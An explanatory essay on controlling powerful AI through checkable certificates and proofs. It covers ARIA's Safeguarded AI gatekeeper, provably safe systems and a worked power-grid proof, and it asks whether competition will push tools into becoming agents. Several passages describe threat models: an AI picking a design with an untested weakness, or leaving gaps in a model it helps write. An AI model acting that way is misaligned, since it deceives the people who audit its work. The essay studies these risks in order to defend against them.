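People don't need a theory of an AI's goals if they accept only answers they can check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, finding an exam timetable with no clashes may take an enormous search, but anyone can quickly check a proposed timetable.

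The provability oracle is an extreme case because its users destroy the certificate and keep only the "yes". Keeping the certificate is far more useful, since it may be the design they wanted, but it lets the AI choose which design they get. If a thousand bridge designs pass every formal test and one has a weakness that nobody thought to test for, the AI could pick that one. Users could remove this choice by insisting on the first passing design in alphabetical order, but they would then need to know that no earlier design passes, and there may be no short certificate for that.

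Asking an AI unpredictable questions can help people check its answers. Suppose you are colour-blind and somebody claims that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You hide the balls behind your back, swap them or not at random, show them again, and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls were identical, the other person would have less than one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that questioning of this general kind can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it would take. The AI would still have to be powerful enough to give the answers.

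All of this works only for questions stated in formal terms. The question "Is this drug safe?" has no certificate. To use a certificate, people have to replace that question with one about a mathematical model of the world.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British government research agency, has been funding work on such models since 2024. The original plan, set out in David Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI's work into the world only with a proof of safety.

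1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the setting in which a system will operate. People audit the model.
2. They write a specification, such as a limit on the probability that somebody is hurt who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.
3. A powerful AI trains a controller for the task and looks for a proof that it meets the specification in the model.
4. A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.
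5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares measurements with the model. A more cautious backup controller takes over when the system can no longer verify that the main one is safe.

This is an attempt to meet all three conditions for one job at a time. The model serves as a simulator and marks the limits of the domain, and the proof makes the controller checkable. Dalrymple hoped to show by experiment that the method could run something valuable, such as an electricity grid, and so persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers.

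In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme was dropping its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. In a May 2026 update of *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Nora Ammann, reports that ARIA has moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time.

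The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. This aim has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where software with formally proven components withstood sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter. But the new aim does less to control powerful AI, because a verified firewall can keep a hostile AI out of a power station but can't restrain it inside the company that built it.

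### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro, who had earlier written about AI drives, propose using proofs much more widely. Powerful hardware would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the hardware's safety rules. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof that the job was safe. AI would find the algorithms, write the code and search for the proofs, much as AlphaZero searches for moves. People would stay in charge of the specifications, with AI's help.

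They expect the final programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. AI would write this code by extracting what a network had learned. Their forecast that AI would soon transform theorem proving has come true, but getting readable code out of a large network looks much harder.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

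A proof covers only what the mathematical description includes. A chip that follows its specification may stop doing so when somebody overheats it. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors, tamper detection and limits on modelling errors among the problems still to solve. They suggest starting with rules that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A thief who talked an employee into revealing a password could still get in without breaking that rule.

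The plan also faces a political obstacle, because it needs a worldwide standard for powerful hardware, including hardware whose owners don't want it. Imposing the standard would be close to a pivotal act. Aguirre's caps have the same difficulty, though he thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips.

### What a proof about a power grid assumes

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's suggested applications, and even a very simple version shows what a certificate can guarantee. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles a second). The frequency falls when customers use more power than generators supply, and rises when they use less. Suppose a neural network controls a large battery and must keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50. In a simplified model with invented numbers, the frequency changes at a rate of

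k · (supply − demand + battery output),

where k is 0.2 hertz per second for each gigawatt. The engineers assume that the gap between supply and demand never exceeds 1 gigawatt, that the battery can deliver 1.2, that measurements are accurate to 0.02 hertz, and that the battery responds within half a second.

The network turns the battery to full power when the measured frequency is 0.3 hertz off. By then the true error may be 0.32 hertz, and it can grow for another half a second. The largest possible error is therefore

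0.3 + 0.02 + (0.2 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.42 hertz.

After that, the battery more than covers the gap and the frequency recovers. The certificate would state this argument formally and include a proof that the network gives the correct order for every possible measurement. For a real grid, the argument would be far more complicated. Ammann hopes AI can learn compact certificates for such systems, which would be hard to find but easy to check.

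The grid can still fail even if the checker confirms every step. Heavy spinning generators slow down changes in frequency, so k rises when solar panels replace them. If k doubles to 0.4, the largest error is 0.52 hertz, which exceeds the 0.5 hertz limit. The gap may also be larger than anyone assumed. With 1.6 gigawatts missing, the error could reach 0.48 hertz before the battery responded, and would pass the limit a quarter of a second later because the battery is too small.

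Something like this happened in Britain in August 2019, when a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators cut out almost together after a lightning strike. The grid operator had enough reserve for a loss of about 1 gigawatt, but the actual loss was much larger, and about a million customers lost power.

Engineers can make such a proof more robust by assuming less. The proof above holds for any k up to 0.36, so they could state that range in the model and use a monitor to detect values outside it. They would need to do the same for the size of the gap, the accuracy of the sensors, how long the battery's charge lasts, and whether the whole grid shares one frequency.

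The specification can be wrong even if the model is correct. If the network could also disconnect customers, it might hold the frequency steady by blacking out a town, and a specification that mentions only frequency would allow this. Dalrymple's limit on harm would rule out the blackout if the engineers had counted blackouts as harm. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case, but a specification for a grid requires much less than that.

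These gaps matter more when a powerful AI searches for the controller. A search for high scores found the proteins that AlphaFold misjudged, and a search for controllers with proofs could likewise find ones that are safe only in the model. An AI that helped write the model could itself leave such a gap in it. Ammann says that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit with particular care.

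### Whether competition turns tools into agents

Even if tools are safe, people may not stick to them. Gwern argues that agents will win for two reasons.

One is economic. In high-speed trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, while a rival without an overseer doesn't have this limit. Gwern also describes "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs. At first the people contributed a great deal, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

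Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conservatively estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. If a job now costs £50 in computing and £50 in human review, and the cost of review stays the same, a fourfold annual fall would cut the computing cost to 78 pence after three years, and review would make up 98 per cent of the bill. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them.

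This part of the argument has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says they do so because users want agents and selling them makes business sense. Bengio agrees about the incentive, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling the pressure to automate work "irresistible".

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by not acting. I find this less convincing as an argument about oversight. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of its input to concentrate on as an action. AlphaFold makes such choices, and they don't affect anyone's ability to switch it off. Choosing laboratory experiments is more relevant to oversight, since people may want to stop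 some of them.

The competition objection is strongest against tools that need a person to approve every step. A proof checker, by contrast, works at machine speed, so a certified grid controller could react as fast as an uncertified one. People would be needed mainly when somebody changed the model or the specification. Some customers may also prefer certified systems, since a grid operator can't use an AI that it doesn't trust.

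Where safer systems cost more, their advocates need a way to stop rivals from undercutting those systems. Aguirre would use liability and caps. Dalrymple hoped that better technology would change the incentives. In his simple game-theoretic model, nobody wants to cooperate if people believe that the safe path would take 30 years and meanwhile earn only 3 per cent of the profit from unconstrained AI. If they instead believe that it would take 13 years and earn 6 per cent, cooperating becomes a rational choice, provided that they expect others to cooperate too.
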